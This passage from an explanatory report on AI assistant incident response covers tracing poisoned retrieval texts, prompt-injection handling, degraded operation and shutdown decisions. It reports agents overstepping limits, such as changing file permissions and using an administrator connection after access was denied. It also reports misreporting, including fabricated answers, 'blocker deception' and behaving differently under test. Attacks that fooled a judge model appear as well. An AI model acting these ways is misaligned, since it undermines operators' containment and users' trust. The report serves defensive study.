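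In the first version of the story, the assistant starts telling customers at 2 pm that returns are free. The news spreads on social media, and so many people ask to return things that the warehouse almost stops working. Investigators find no trace of the hidden instruction. Company G says the model was working normally, and Company H finds nothing unusual in its logs. Company I suspends the assistant because nobody can identify the cause.

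In the second version, monitoring software detects the strange edit and switches the assistant to a backup FAQ, so customers keep getting correct answers. Company I's system also produces a report on the attack, and the companies use the details to make the model harder to trick.

Company I could have solved the first case with a log of retrieved documents, which is much simpler than an incident judge. The log would have shown that the assistant retrieved the same FAQ document each time it promised free returns.

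The second version is rather optimistic. Shops sometimes make returns free, so the software would have to tell an attack from a real policy change, perhaps by checking who made the edit.

### Removing passages and comparing answers

Sometimes the records leave several suspects. If the model received five chunks about warranties, staff can remove one, ask the question again and see whether the answer changes. Software that can read the probabilities the model gives to possible answers can measure the effect:

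**score of a chunk = probability of the original answer with all chunks − probability without that chunk**

If the model gives "five years" a probability of 0.9 with all five chunks and 0.2 without the help page, the help page scores 0.7.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) explains how this test can fail. If two chunks both promise a five-year warranty, removing either one makes little difference, so both get low scores. Testing each chunk alone would catch them but miss chunks that cause a mistake only together. For example, one chunk might say that premium machines have a five-year warranty, and another might wrongly list this machine as premium.

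Shapley values, a method from game theory, deal with both problems by measuring what each chunk adds to every possible combination of the others. Five chunks have only 32 combinations, but 200 chunks have far too many to test, so the software has to sample them. *SelfCite* (2025) describes a related method, ContextCite, which removes random sets of passages, measures the probability of the original answer each time and fits a linear equation to the results. Each passage's weight in the equation is its score.

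Another method, *AttnTrace* (2025), uses attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that control how much it draws on each part of the text. *AttnTrace* reports better speed and accuracy than earlier methods. However, an operator that rents a closed model usually can't see these weights and may not get probabilities either. It can still remove passages and compare the answers by eye.

Removal tests are also unreliable when the model already learned a passage's content in training. If it learned that this brand offers five-year warranties, removing the help page wouldn't change the answer, so the page would look harmless even if it was wrong.

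Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four context attribution methods, including ContextCite and TracLLM. They compared how each method ranked the passages before and after the model had learned some of the same information in training. With Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. The methods also couldn't reliably identify which passages contained information the model had already learned.

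A simple precaution is to ask the question without any passages. If the answer is still "five years", withdrawing the page won't be enough, and the operator should add a page with the correct warranty. This will probably help, because models tend to favour the passages they are given. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models relied on the passage in 87.1% of cases where either the passage or their training could have supplied the answer. They may do so less often when the passage and their training disagree.

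In the same experiments, irrelevant passages raised errors by up to about 70% when a model relied on them but needed its own knowledge instead. In such a case the document may be accurate, and the operator should fix the search rather than withdraw the document.

### Tracing planted texts

If an attacker has planted several texts, any that staff miss can replace the removed ones in the search results, as near-duplicates can.

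RAGForensics, the first system for tracing texts planted to cause wrong answers, searches repeatedly. It starts with a question and the wrong answer that a user reported. It retrieves the five texts closest to the question and uses a language model to judge whether each one is meant to produce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It removes the texts that the model flags and searches again until it has found five that the model judges harmless.

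*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a method for tracing wrong answers to the planted texts that caused them. The tests covered three attacks on three question-answering datasets, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. The method classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts correctly. At worst, it flagged 2.7% of the harmless texts and missed 3.2% of the planted ones. It can't trace attacks that produce random wrong answers, because those answers give too little information about which text caused them.

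The team also suggests asking the original question again after removing the flagged texts. If the answer is still wrong in the same way, they conclude that an attack didn't cause the error.

That conclusion is only safe if RAGForensics has found every planted text. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, tested RAGForensics on more sophisticated attacks. It reports that the tool missed 79% of the texts planted by an attack called Phantom on one dataset and 87% on another, because instructions in those texts misled the language model that was supposed to judge them. An operator that followed the procedure would have kept getting the bad answer and wrongly ruled out an attack.

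The AI Safety Institute's incident judge could fail in the same way. CoSAI warns that attackers may target AI tools used in investigations and suggests running them in an isolated environment.

The later system, RAGOrigin, doesn't ask a model for a verdict on each text. It works in three steps:

1. It takes texts in order of their similarity to the question, five at a time, and has the assistant's model answer from each batch. It stops when at least half of the batches tested have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. This usually leaves a few dozen suspects.
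2. It gives each suspect three scores: how close its embedding is to the question's, how well a language model can predict the question from it, and how strongly it leads the model to the wrong answer. It puts the scores on a common scale and averages them.
3. It divides the suspects into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, and labels the high-scoring texts as planted.

In the main tests of nine attacks on five datasets, RAGOrigin flagged at most 3% of harmless texts and missed fewer than 1% of planted ones. After the researchers removed the flagged texts, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. A trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight powerful graphics processors and cost no more than $0.0004 in model fees.

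These results may not carry over to honest mistakes. The attackers in these tests wrote texts to match particular questions, which helps RAGOrigin recognise them, but an outdated warranty page isn't written that way. RAGOrigin also always divides the suspect texts into two groups, so it could flag harmless texts when the fault is in the model. A person should check the flagged texts before anyone deletes them.

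Cui and Liu's RAGCharacter looks for the exact words at fault. It hides up to five chunks from the logged prompt, one at a time, and has the model answer again each time. It then does the same with up to five sentences and up to 12 shorter phrases from the chunk that matters most. Finally, it repeatedly halves the most important phrase to find the smallest part that matters. The steps before the halving take at most 22 new answers, or under four minutes at ten seconds each, although the software may repeat the whole process up to three times. An initial shortcut often finds the words with a single new answer.

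Cui and Liu tested it with five attacks and six models. They measured its accuracy with F1, which is 1 for a perfect result and falls if the software misses planted characters or selects others. Average scores were 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions, a set of Google searches answered from Wikipedia, and 0.69 to 0.96 on the noisier MS-MARCO, which uses Bing searches and ordinary web pages.

RAGCharacter is useful if an operator wants to remove one bad sentence from an otherwise good page. But it traces only wrong answers that match something in the retrieved text, and on MS-MARCO many wrong answers didn't. GPT-5-mini, a newer model, declined to answer in 88% to 97% of the attacks, so there were few wrong answers to trace.

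### Halving the list of suspects

Staff can find a faulty source by experiment even if the records are missing, though the operator may need to stop more of the assistant while they look. Suppose the assistant has 16 sources and only source 11 causes the warranty mistake. On an isolated copy of the assistant, staff connect half the suspects, ask the question and keep whichever half must contain the fault:

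| Test | Sources connected | Answer | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | Correct | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 9 to 12 | Wrong | 9 to 12 |
| 3 | 9 and 10 | Correct | 11 and 12 |
| 4 | 11 | Wrong | 11 |

Checking the sources one by one could take 15 tests. With halving, the number grows very slowly:

**tests needed = log₂(number of sources), rounded up**

So 64 sources need six tests, and 100 need seven.

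Testing the most likely source first can be quicker. Suppose one source changed an hour before the first bad answer, and staff think there is a 60% chance that it caused the problem. If they test it first and are wrong, they need four more tests to check the other 15 sources. The average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 tests.

Halving assumes that a single source is at fault. Suppose sources 3 and 11 cause the mistake only when the assistant has both. No test would connect them together, so the assistant would answer correctly every time and staff would blame source 16, which is harmless.

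They could instead leave everything connected except the half they are testing. If the mistake disappears, that half contains something the mistake needs. This finds one of the pair, and disconnecting either one is enough to stop the mistake. But it can fail if two sources each cause the mistake alone, since the other one may still be connected:

| Fault | Connect only the half being tested | Disconnect only the half being tested |
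|---|---|---|
| One source | Finds it | Finds it |
| Two sources, each enough alone | Finds one of them | May blame a harmless source |
| Two sources that must be together | May blame a harmless source | Finds one of them |

Three extra checks catch most of these errors. Before the search, staff should confirm that the mistake appears when every source is connected and disappears when none are. If it remains, the fault is probably in the model or its instructions. After the search, they should reconnect everything except the suspect. If the mistake returns, either they have the wrong source or another source is also causing it, and they need to search again.

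Wang and colleagues use a version of this search that can look for several texts at once. To find up to five texts among 200, their software makes ten groups of 20, scores each group's effect on the answer and keeps the five with the highest scores. It splits each of those in half, then scores and selects again until each group is a single text. TracLLM, which combines this search with more careful scoring, found 89% of the texts planted by one attack in a test on the Natural Questions dataset.

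Staff should ask the question several times in each test, as they would when checking a removal. If the faulty source causes the mistake in 30% of answers, asking ten times reduces the chance of missing it to about 3% per test (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). At ten seconds an answer, four tests take less than seven minutes.

Disconnecting a source also changes what the search finds. Cui and Liu warn that a mistake may disappear because the search now returns different passages, even if the passages staff removed were harmless. If the operator has logged the full prompt, staff can avoid this by deleting passages from the prompt and leaving the sources connected.

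### Three responses to prompt injection

An attacker's instructions in something the model reads are called a prompt injection, and what to disable depends on where they entered. CoSAI's playbook begins with software that scans users' messages, retrieved text and agents' settings for known attack patterns. If it finds one, the response depends on the point of entry:

| Point of entry | Response |
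|---|---|
| A user's message | Suspend that session and have a person review its history |
| A retrieved document or web page | Check the text more strictly, rank it lower or remove it |
| An agent's settings | Take the agent offline and begin a security review |

In all three cases, the operator then sends the trace to its security team and logs the incident. The differences make sense because a message usually affects one conversation, a document can affect everyone who asks about its subject, and an agent's settings affect everything it does.

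In the hypothetical FAQ attack, quarantining the document would be safer than ranking it lower, because a slightly different question could bring a lower-ranked document back to the top.

The playbook selects only one response, which may not be enough. Copies of the instructions may remain in an agent's memory after the operator removes the document. If the operator suspends an attacker's session, the attacker may open another, so the operator may have to block the account.

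If the scan finds nothing, the playbook has no further steps. A new kind of attack may not match any known pattern, so staff investigating a suspicious answer should read the full prompt themselves before ruling out an injection.

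## What does the assistant do when a source is missing?

After staff disable a faulty source, users keep asking questions that need it. The assistant is then in degraded mode, meaning it keeps running without some sources or functions.

Suppose a public body's benefits assistant reads a table of this year's rates and some guidance pages written last year. An import error scrambles the assistant's copy of the table, so staff disable that copy. The table on the public website is still correct. A user then asks how much a benefit pays each week.

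The assistant could say that it can't check this year's rates at the moment. It could answer from another source, such as last year's guidance, which gives £92 when the rate is now £96. It could answer from what the model learned in training, which might be the rate from any year. Or it could invent a figure. The last three replies can look the same to the user, who sees a confidently stated amount.

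### An empty result and a disabled source

The model cannot directly detect which data sources staff have turned off. It works from the text that other software gives it, and that text often does not show that a source is missing.

Suppose the assistant can also look up people's accounts, and the gateway responds to every call to the disabled accounts database with an empty list. A user asks, "Do I have any repayments to make?" An empty list would normally mean that the user owes nothing, but here it means only that the database wasn't checked. The model receives the same empty list in both cases, so the assistant may tell a user who owes £400 that they owe nothing.

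A search of a vector index may still return the usual five passages after some are excluded, because others take their place. These may include outdated information, such as last year's rate. If staff hide a connector's tool instead, the model has no sign that a tool was removed.

The model can tell these situations apart only if the gateway or the search software adds a message that staff have disabled the source.

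### Experiments with insufficient information

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied what models do when the retrieved text isn't enough to answer the question. They call the text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer. They used 452 questions from one dataset and 500 from each of two others, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro label the text for each as sufficient or insufficient. In a check on 115 examples, its labels were 93% accurate. They then sorted the models' responses into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

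Even with insufficient text, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly. Some of these were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess, and for others it could fill a gap from its training. Otherwise, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they abstained.

Adding retrieved text also made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% of questions to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of the drop is welcome, because the text contained the answers to many of the questions. But Joren and colleagues suspect that having any text makes a model more confident.

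These models are now old, and a newer experiment comes closer to the situation after a source has been cut off. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) gave 27 models access to a March 2025 copy of a wiki about the video game Minecraft. They asked 700 questions that the copy could answer and 300 about features that the wiki didn't cover until later. For those 300, a search could find related pages but not the one with the answer.

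Thakur and colleagues tested 40 combinations of model and settings. In 38 of them, the model was significantly more likely to abstain from answering when it searched once than when it didn't search. This differs from Joren and colleagues' result, perhaps because Thakur and colleagues counted abstentions only on questions that the models couldn't answer. But when they let the model search up to two more times, abstentions fell in 30 of the 40 combinations, while accuracy on the answerable questions hardly changed. An assistant that keeps searching after a source becomes unavailable may therefore be more likely to give an unsupported answer. Newer and larger models were not reliably better at abstaining when they lacked the answer.

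Some models answered that the item they were asked about did not exist. When asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides, one model replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide none, when the correct answer was four. A benefits assistant could make the same mistake about a new payment that appears only in the disabled table, and if the user believed the answer, they would not apply for the payment.

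Some 2026 models usually abstain when the evidence can't settle a question. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test about satellite images, includes 12 such questions, and each model tried each one three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 runs, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in only five.

Models can also be too cautious. On answerable questions that needed a map, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 58.5% of runs and was right in 98% of the rest. GPT-6 Sol abstained in 8.1% and was right in 77.9% of the rest. Out of 100 questions, Astra would give about 41 right answers and 1 wrong, and Sol about 72 right and 20 wrong. Astra's balance seems better for deciding whether somebody qualifies for a benefit, while Sol's might be acceptable for suggesting which leaflet to read.

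### Agents whose tools fail

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested agents on 30 tasks that used real files, databases and a small web server. They made a tool fail during each task but left another way to reach the right answer. Across 2,100 runs with four models, the agents got the right answer in 45.6% of runs and admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%. In the other 17.3%, they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, which Kaynar and colleagues call fabrication.

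Partial data caused the most trouble. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the real total was $48,750. To confirm that the data caused the fabrication, the team repeated 27 of the tasks and changed only what the failing tool returned:

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Admitted failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
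| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Each row covers 324 runs, so the gap in fabrication between an empty result and an explicit message is only about 12 runs and could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated after receiving the explicit message, but Llama 3.1 8B still did in 33% of runs.

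The result for partial data is much clearer, and it matters for selective disabling, which often leaves part of a source available. If staff block the pages on disability benefits and a user asks, "Which benefits can I claim?", the assistant may give a list that looks complete but omits disability benefits. Totals and comparisons can also be wrong because of the missing data.

Instructing the agent to report unavailable data and never make up a value reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, with almost no loss of correct answers. The instruction didn't help with partial data, where the fabrication rate went from 38% to 40%, since an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed.

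Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor, in which a stronger model watches for errors and ordinary code checks whether the figures in the final answer appear in the tools' results. The monitor cut fabrication to 10.8% and raised correct answers to 56.3%. It helped less with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a shortened table produces no error and a total calculated from it matches the rows the agent received. Last year's £92 would also pass this check, since it appears in a retrieved page.

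### Agents that retry, give up or get round the cut

An agent may also waste time retrying a source that staff have disabled. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials. *ComplexMCP* (2026) describes the opposite problem, "polite surrender", in which agents treat a temporary glitch as permanent and stop. An agent needs to know whether a retry could work, but a bare error message often omits this.

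More informative messages can help. *Same Error, Different Recovery* cites another experiment in which software attached a note to each faulty result, naming the problem and the tools the model could use to recover. The average success rate across four models rose from 10.9% to 28.1%.

A capable agent may also treat the deliberate removal of a source as a fault to repair. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' tests, the agent lacked permission to read a file. When the team let agents change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. This was a good result in the experiment, but if an operator had removed the permission to contain a leak, the agent would have undone the containment.

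OpenAI found similar behaviour when it simulated using GPT-6 Astra on its staff's coding tasks. A user asked the model to add fake accounts to a test workspace. When the model was denied access through the normal route, it used an administrator's connection to write directly to the database without asking. In a separate test, OpenAI changed an agent's permissions or the scope of its task partway through. Agents running on the same model responded properly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 with an explicit permission change.

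Telling an agent plainly that a source is off limits is worthwhile, but the gateway and the source should still reject the agent's calls. The agent also shouldn't hold any credentials that would let it restore access.

### OpenAI's finding on unmentioned obstacles

OpenAI also tests whether its models report that a tool is missing. It gives a model a task that would normally need a web search, makes the search tool unavailable and checks whether the final message mentions the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it in 77.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran this test without the standard instructions its products use to prevent such omissions.

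In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed more often than their predecessors to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

An operator that builds an assistant on these models would presumably have to write similar instructions itself. The prompt in *When Tools Fail* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faulty tools, is a useful starting point. It forbids replacing a tool's result with the model's own knowledge. If an agent can't complete a required step, the prompt tells it to stop and report which step failed and why.

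### Three ways to answer the benefits question

Return to the benefits assistant, and suppose the income limit has also changed, from £310 a week last year to £320 this year. The operator could let the assistant answer silently from last year's guidance, add a notice, or make it refuse questions about rates and limits:

| Question | Silent answer | Answer with a notice | Refusal confined to rates and limits |
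|---|---|---|---|
| "Roughly how much is it a week?" | £92 | £92 last year; this year's rate may be different | No figure, but a link to the current table |
| "I earn £315 a week. Do I qualify?" | No | Not under last year's limit, which may have changed | Can't say; gives a link and a telephone number |
| "How do I apply?" | Correct answer | Correct answer | Correct answer |

The worst choice is to answer without saying that a source is missing. A person who earns £315 would be told they don't qualify when they do, and would lose £96 for every week they put off applying. Citing a source wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake, because the link would lead to an official page that does give a limit of £310.

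A notice works well for the rough estimate, since £92 is close enough for planning a budget. It works less well for the question about qualifying, because some people will read "not under last year's limit" and stop there. The assistant should decline to say whether they qualify and send them to the current table. The question about how to apply doesn't depend on the table, so a warning there would only teach users to ignore warnings.

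Asking the model to judge whether it has enough information wouldn't reliably catch the outdated limit. Text can be sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition and still be wrong, and a page that gives a limit of £310 supports a plausible answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages in which the researchers had replaced the right answer with a believable wrong one. As the title indicates, instructing the models to abstain didn't reliably prevent errors. A model that hasn't learned the right figure elsewhere can't detect the change from the passage alone. The operator should therefore label each page with the dates it covers. While the current table is missing, the operator should also exclude old rates and limits from the search for questions that depend on them.

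### A "source disabled" signal

When staff disable a source, the gateway should return a status that software can read, such as this:

```
status:        source_disabled
source:        benefit_rates_current
topics:        rates, income limits
since:         2026-12-05 09:40
retry:         no
alternatives:  none
user_notice:   "I can't check this year's rates at the moment."
```

The `status` field shows whether a source is disabled or returned an empty result. The `retry` field signals that an agent should not keep calling the source, and the `alternatives` field specifies whether it may use another one. Without `alternatives`, an agent could reasonably try last year's guidance.

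When the search software excludes a source from an index, it should attach the same status, because the assistant never calls the source and the gateway has no call to refuse. If the source is only partly disabled, the status should specify which part is missing. Otherwise the model could treat a partial list as complete.

An attacker could write "source disabled" in a document to make the assistant refuse to answer. The operator should therefore send each source's status in a separate field that only the operator's software can fill in, and instruct the model to ignore similar claims in retrieved text. The notice to users doesn't need to explain why a source was disabled, because the reason might help an attacker.

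### Refusing one topic

The operator needs to list in advance which subjects depend on each source, so that the assistant can refuse questions about them when that source is disabled. When staff disable the rates table, for example, the software finds "rates" and "income limits" listed under it and refuses questions about both. Many assistants, including GOV.UK Chat, already sort questions by type before searching, and the same step can identify questions about these subjects.

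The sorting software will miss some questions that depend on the table and flag some that don't. Suppose the assistant gets 1,000 questions a day, of which 150 depend on the table. If the software recognises 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it will miss seven or eight questions a day, and 17 people will get a needless refusal. Many of the missed questions will be like "Would I qualify?", which needs the income limit but doesn't mention it.

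Checking the draft answer can catch some of these errors. While the table is disabled, the software could hold back any draft that contains an amount of money or says whether somebody qualifies. Another option is the "quote-or-abstain" rule in *MuninAI* (2026), a system for research groups. Under this rule, the assistant can answer only if it quotes a supporting sentence. This should stop many answers that come only from training, but the assistant could still quote the old £310 limit unless the operator also restricted quotations to current pages.

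Thakur and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, taken from another benchmark. It told models to answer only from the retrieved text, and the models then declined many questions they could have answered.

### Notices that don't depend on the model

Models sometimes fail to mention obstacles, so the app itself should display the notice that a source is missing. The app then has to work out which answers need one.

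If staff have quarantined the source's chunks but left them in the index, the software can run each search twice, once without the chunks and once with them. If a quarantined chunk would have been in the top five results, the answer probably needs a notice. The second search only has to return the chunks' labels, so the quarantined text never reaches the model. This method requires one extra search per question, and it stops working once somebody deletes the chunks.

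For a live connector, the software can add the notice whenever the gateway refuses a call. It can't do this if staff have hidden the tool, because the model may then make no call. In that case, the software has to use the list of topics to decide whether to add the notice.

The assistant should tell the user what is missing, how this affects the answer and how else to get the information. A notice such as "Some services may be limited" does none of this. If another program will read the answer, the warning should also be in a separate field, because the program might copy a figure such as £92 and drop the sentence around it.

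### Testing with each source removed

Before an emergency, an operator can test how its assistant handles missing sources by disabling each one in turn on an isolated copy. For each source, staff should ask some questions that only it can answer, some that need it together with other sources, and some that don't need it. The last group shows whether the assistant refuses questions it could still answer. *ToolFailBench* (2026) has a similar design, with 750 tasks that need a tool and 250 that don't.

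With 12 sources, 30 questions for each and five attempts at each question, the operator would collect 12 × 30 × 5 = 1,800 answers. At ten seconds an answer, that takes five hours, or less if several run at once. For each answer, staff should record whether the assistant admits the gap, uses a permitted alternative, relies on its training, invents something or refuses needlessly. Testing the removal of every possible pair of sources would require 66 more rounds, so it makes sense to test only pairs likely to fail together, such as two that share a credential.

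The tests should use the same switches that staff would use in an emergency, because hiding a tool, filtering an index and refusing a call give the model different information. Random failures are a poor substitute because an agent can often get past them by retrying, while every call to a disabled source fails. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), for example, rejects up to 30% of tool calls to imitate an unreliable network. At that rate, if rejections are independent, an agent that tries three times will get through 97% of the time.

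Staff should repeat the tests whenever the model changes, since the GPT-6.2 results show that a newer model can be worse at reporting obstacles. The questions should also look like those users ordinarily ask, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does with the public. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

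## When is a narrow cut better than a full shutdown?

Suppose a retailer's assistant starts showing some customers other people's orders. The most likely cause is the connector to the orders database. Staff could disable the connector and leave the assistant answering questions about products, opening hours and returns, or they could shut down the whole assistant until they know what went wrong.

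### The case for a narrow cut

If one customer in ten asks a question that needs the orders database, cutting off only that database lets the assistant keep answering the other nine. In a full shutdown, all ten have to phone the shop, search the website or give up.

Staff may also act sooner when they can make a narrow cut. An engineer on duty may not want to turn off the whole assistant without asking a manager, but might disable one connector within minutes. A narrow cut after 2 minutes can do more good than a full shutdown after 20, even if it sometimes misses the fault. But a miss can do more damage than waiting would have, because staff may think they have fixed the problem and stop looking. A fast narrow cut is only worthwhile if somebody then checks that the leak has stopped.

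Several companies that sell controls for AI agents argued for graduated responses in 2026. In *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026), ServiceNow vice president Bhakti Pitre would pause and investigate an agent that merely stops producing results, but would "pull the plug" if an attacker tricked an agent that may offer 10% discounts into offering 100%. ClawForge, which sells switches that can cover one user, one environment or one set of tools, recommends them in *Kill switches for AI assistants*.

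These companies have an obvious interest in the argument, but organisations with nothing to sell give similar advice. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends looking for the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt the incident. It says a broader measure may be justified if, for example, an agent has escaped without its operator noticing. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, lists a narrow first step for each type of incident. For a data leak, it advises that, until operators understand the problem, they disable the affected connector or source and limit the assistant to a smaller group of users.

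### The case for stopping everything

A narrow cut works only if staff have identified the right cause, and early theories are often wrong. On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had an outage of over two hours. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025), its engineers spent roughly the first 40 minutes on the theory that attackers were flooding the network. The real trigger was a change to permissions in one of Cloudflare's own databases, as its chief executive explained in Prince (2025), *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. The operator of an AI assistant could easily make the same kind of mistake. If the retailer's staff spent 40 minutes investigating the wrong connector, the assistant would keep showing people's orders all that time.

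A narrow cut may fail even when the diagnosis is correct if the assistant can still reach the same orders through a second connector or a copied index. A full shutdown also blocks routes that nobody remembered to list.

The case for a full shutdown is even stronger for agents. Shutting down an agent probably stops tasks it has already scheduled, while disabling a source doesn't, though neither can recall an email the agent has already sent.

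The best argument for a narrow cut is that a full shutdown can fail too. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) describes a commercial product that blocks the credentials an agent needs. Its maker promises that this works even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios concludes that an off switch AI can't defeat "won't be easy" to build. A narrow cut can also be enough when the cause is clear. When Asana found the bug in its connector, it only needed to take down that connector, not the rest of its service.

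### A simple model

The choice depends on four quantities:

- **V** is the value the operator and its users lose in each hour of full shutdown.
- **f** is the fraction of V that they lose each hour with only the narrow cut.
- **H** is the harm the fault does each hour if it continues.
- **q** is the chance that it continues after the narrow cut.

The expected cost of each option per hour is then:

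| Option | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| Leave everything running | H |
| Narrow cut | fV + qH |
| Full shutdown | V |

The narrow cut is better than a full shutdown when fV + qH is less than V, which rearranges to:

**qH < (1 − f)V**

The left side is the harm that may get past the narrow cut, and the right side is the value it preserves.

Suppose the retailer loses £10,000 for each hour that the assistant is off, £1,000 for each hour that it runs without the orders database, and £100,000 for each hour that the leak continues. The narrow cut saves £9,000 an hour compared with a full shutdown, so it is better only if q is below 9,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.09. If staff are less than 91% sure that the connector is the only cause, they should shut the assistant down.

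Few people can be 91% sure ten minutes into an emergency, so under the model, a full shutdown is often better for a serious leak. But the result depends heavily on H. If the assistant were giving out wrong opening hours and the harm were £20,000 an hour, the narrow cut would be better at any q below 45%.

Hesitation also matters in the model. If staff would make a narrow cut after 2 minutes but take 20 to agree on a full shutdown, the extra 18 minutes of leaking costs £30,000, as much as three hours of full shutdown.

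The model assumes that a full shutdown always stops the harm, which favors the full shutdown. If the shutdown has its own chance r of failing, perhaps because an agent can reach a database without going through the gateway, the condition becomes (q − r)H < (1 − f)V. With r at 5%, the limit on q rises from 9% to 14%.

The model also treats f as a share of lost service, but the assistant can give wrong answers when a source is missing. The narrow cut causes these errors, so f should include their harm. If the wrong answers do more damage than all the good answers are worth, f is greater than 1 and a narrow cut can't be better than a full shutdown, however sure staff are of the cause.

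### Harm that can't be undone

Measuring harm per hour works when the harm builds up steadily. tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026), an engineer's blog post, calculates the minimum harm from an incident by multiplying the rate of harm by the time between the decision to stop the system and the moment it actually stops. The post also notes that people can correct wrong queue entries by hand but cannot recall an email.

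Some harm comes all at once. If the next leaked order reveals the address of somebody hiding from a violent former partner, the first minute may do most of the damage. The operator can represent this as a one-off loss L, which happens if the fault continues at all. Over an emergency that lasts T hours, the condition becomes:

**q(HT + L) < (1 − f)VT**

If L is £1 million and the emergency lasts four hours, q must be below 36,000 ÷ 1,400,000, or about 2.6%, which hardly any narrow cut would achieve.

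Harm that has already happened doesn't count in this calculation, however bad it is, because neither a narrow cut nor a full shutdown can reverse it. Staff who have just discovered a terrible leak may want to turn everything off even though the leak is over, but the model includes only what could still happen.

A shutdown can cause irreversible harm too. If a public body turns off its assistant on the last day to claim a benefit, some people may lose the payment. That loss belongs in V, and it could justify keeping part of the service open when the hourly figures alone wouldn't.

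### When the estimates are uncertain

Nobody knows q exactly. Staff might think there is an 80% chance that they understand the fault, in which case q is 2%, and a 20% chance that they don't, in which case it is 40%. The average is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.6%. The retailer should shut down the assistant because this average is above the 9% limit, even though the most likely value is far below it.

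Errors in q and H also tend to go together, because a fault that staff have misunderstood is often bigger than it looks. Imagine two equally likely situations:

| Situation | q | H | Expected harm per hour (qH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff understand the fault | 2% | £20,000 | £400 |
| The fault is wider than they think | 16% | £180,000 | £28,800 |
| Average | 9% | £100,000 | £14,600 |

The true expected harm is £14,600, so the full shutdown is clearly better. Multiplying the average q by the average H gives only £9,000, exactly the break-even point, so using separate best guesses for q and H makes a narrow cut look safer than it is.

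V is usually the easiest of the four to estimate because an operator can use sales, calls to staff or the number of people using the assistant to work it out before an emergency. The operator can also set rough values of H in advance for a few kinds of fault, so staff only have to judge q during the emergency.

### ChatGPT in March 2023

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw titles from other people's chat histories. OpenAI could have made a narrow cut by hiding chat history, but it took the whole service offline. Its later findings show why this was a good decision.

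OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains the fault. The company's servers kept user information in a cache and shared a pool of connections to that cache. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply could stay in the connection, and the next request might receive it. This usually produced an error, but if the leftover data was of the type the next request expected, a user got somebody else's information. At 1 a.m. Pacific time, OpenAI had made a change that greatly increased the number of cancelled requests.

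Hiding chat history would not have protected subscribers' payment details. OpenAI later found that the same bug might also have exposed these details for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Another subscriber could have seen their name, email address, payment address, card type, expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. Some of this appeared on the "My account" page, and some was in confirmation emails sent to the wrong people.

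OpenAI's status log, *ChatGPT Web Interface Incident* (2023), shows that the service came back before users' conversation history did. At 9:41 a.m. Pacific time (converted from the log's UTC), OpenAI reported that it was investigating, and at 11:58 it reported that it had identified the cause. It had begun gradually releasing the fix by 1:12 p.m., and at 2:14 p.m. it announced that the service was back without conversation history. All users had the service again by 7:54 p.m., but OpenAI was still working on the history. It later restored the history except for the morning of 20 March, which it withheld to prevent the problem from recurring, according to an alert quoted in TechRadar's *It wasn't just you, ChatGPT just fixed a 'significant' bug* (2023).

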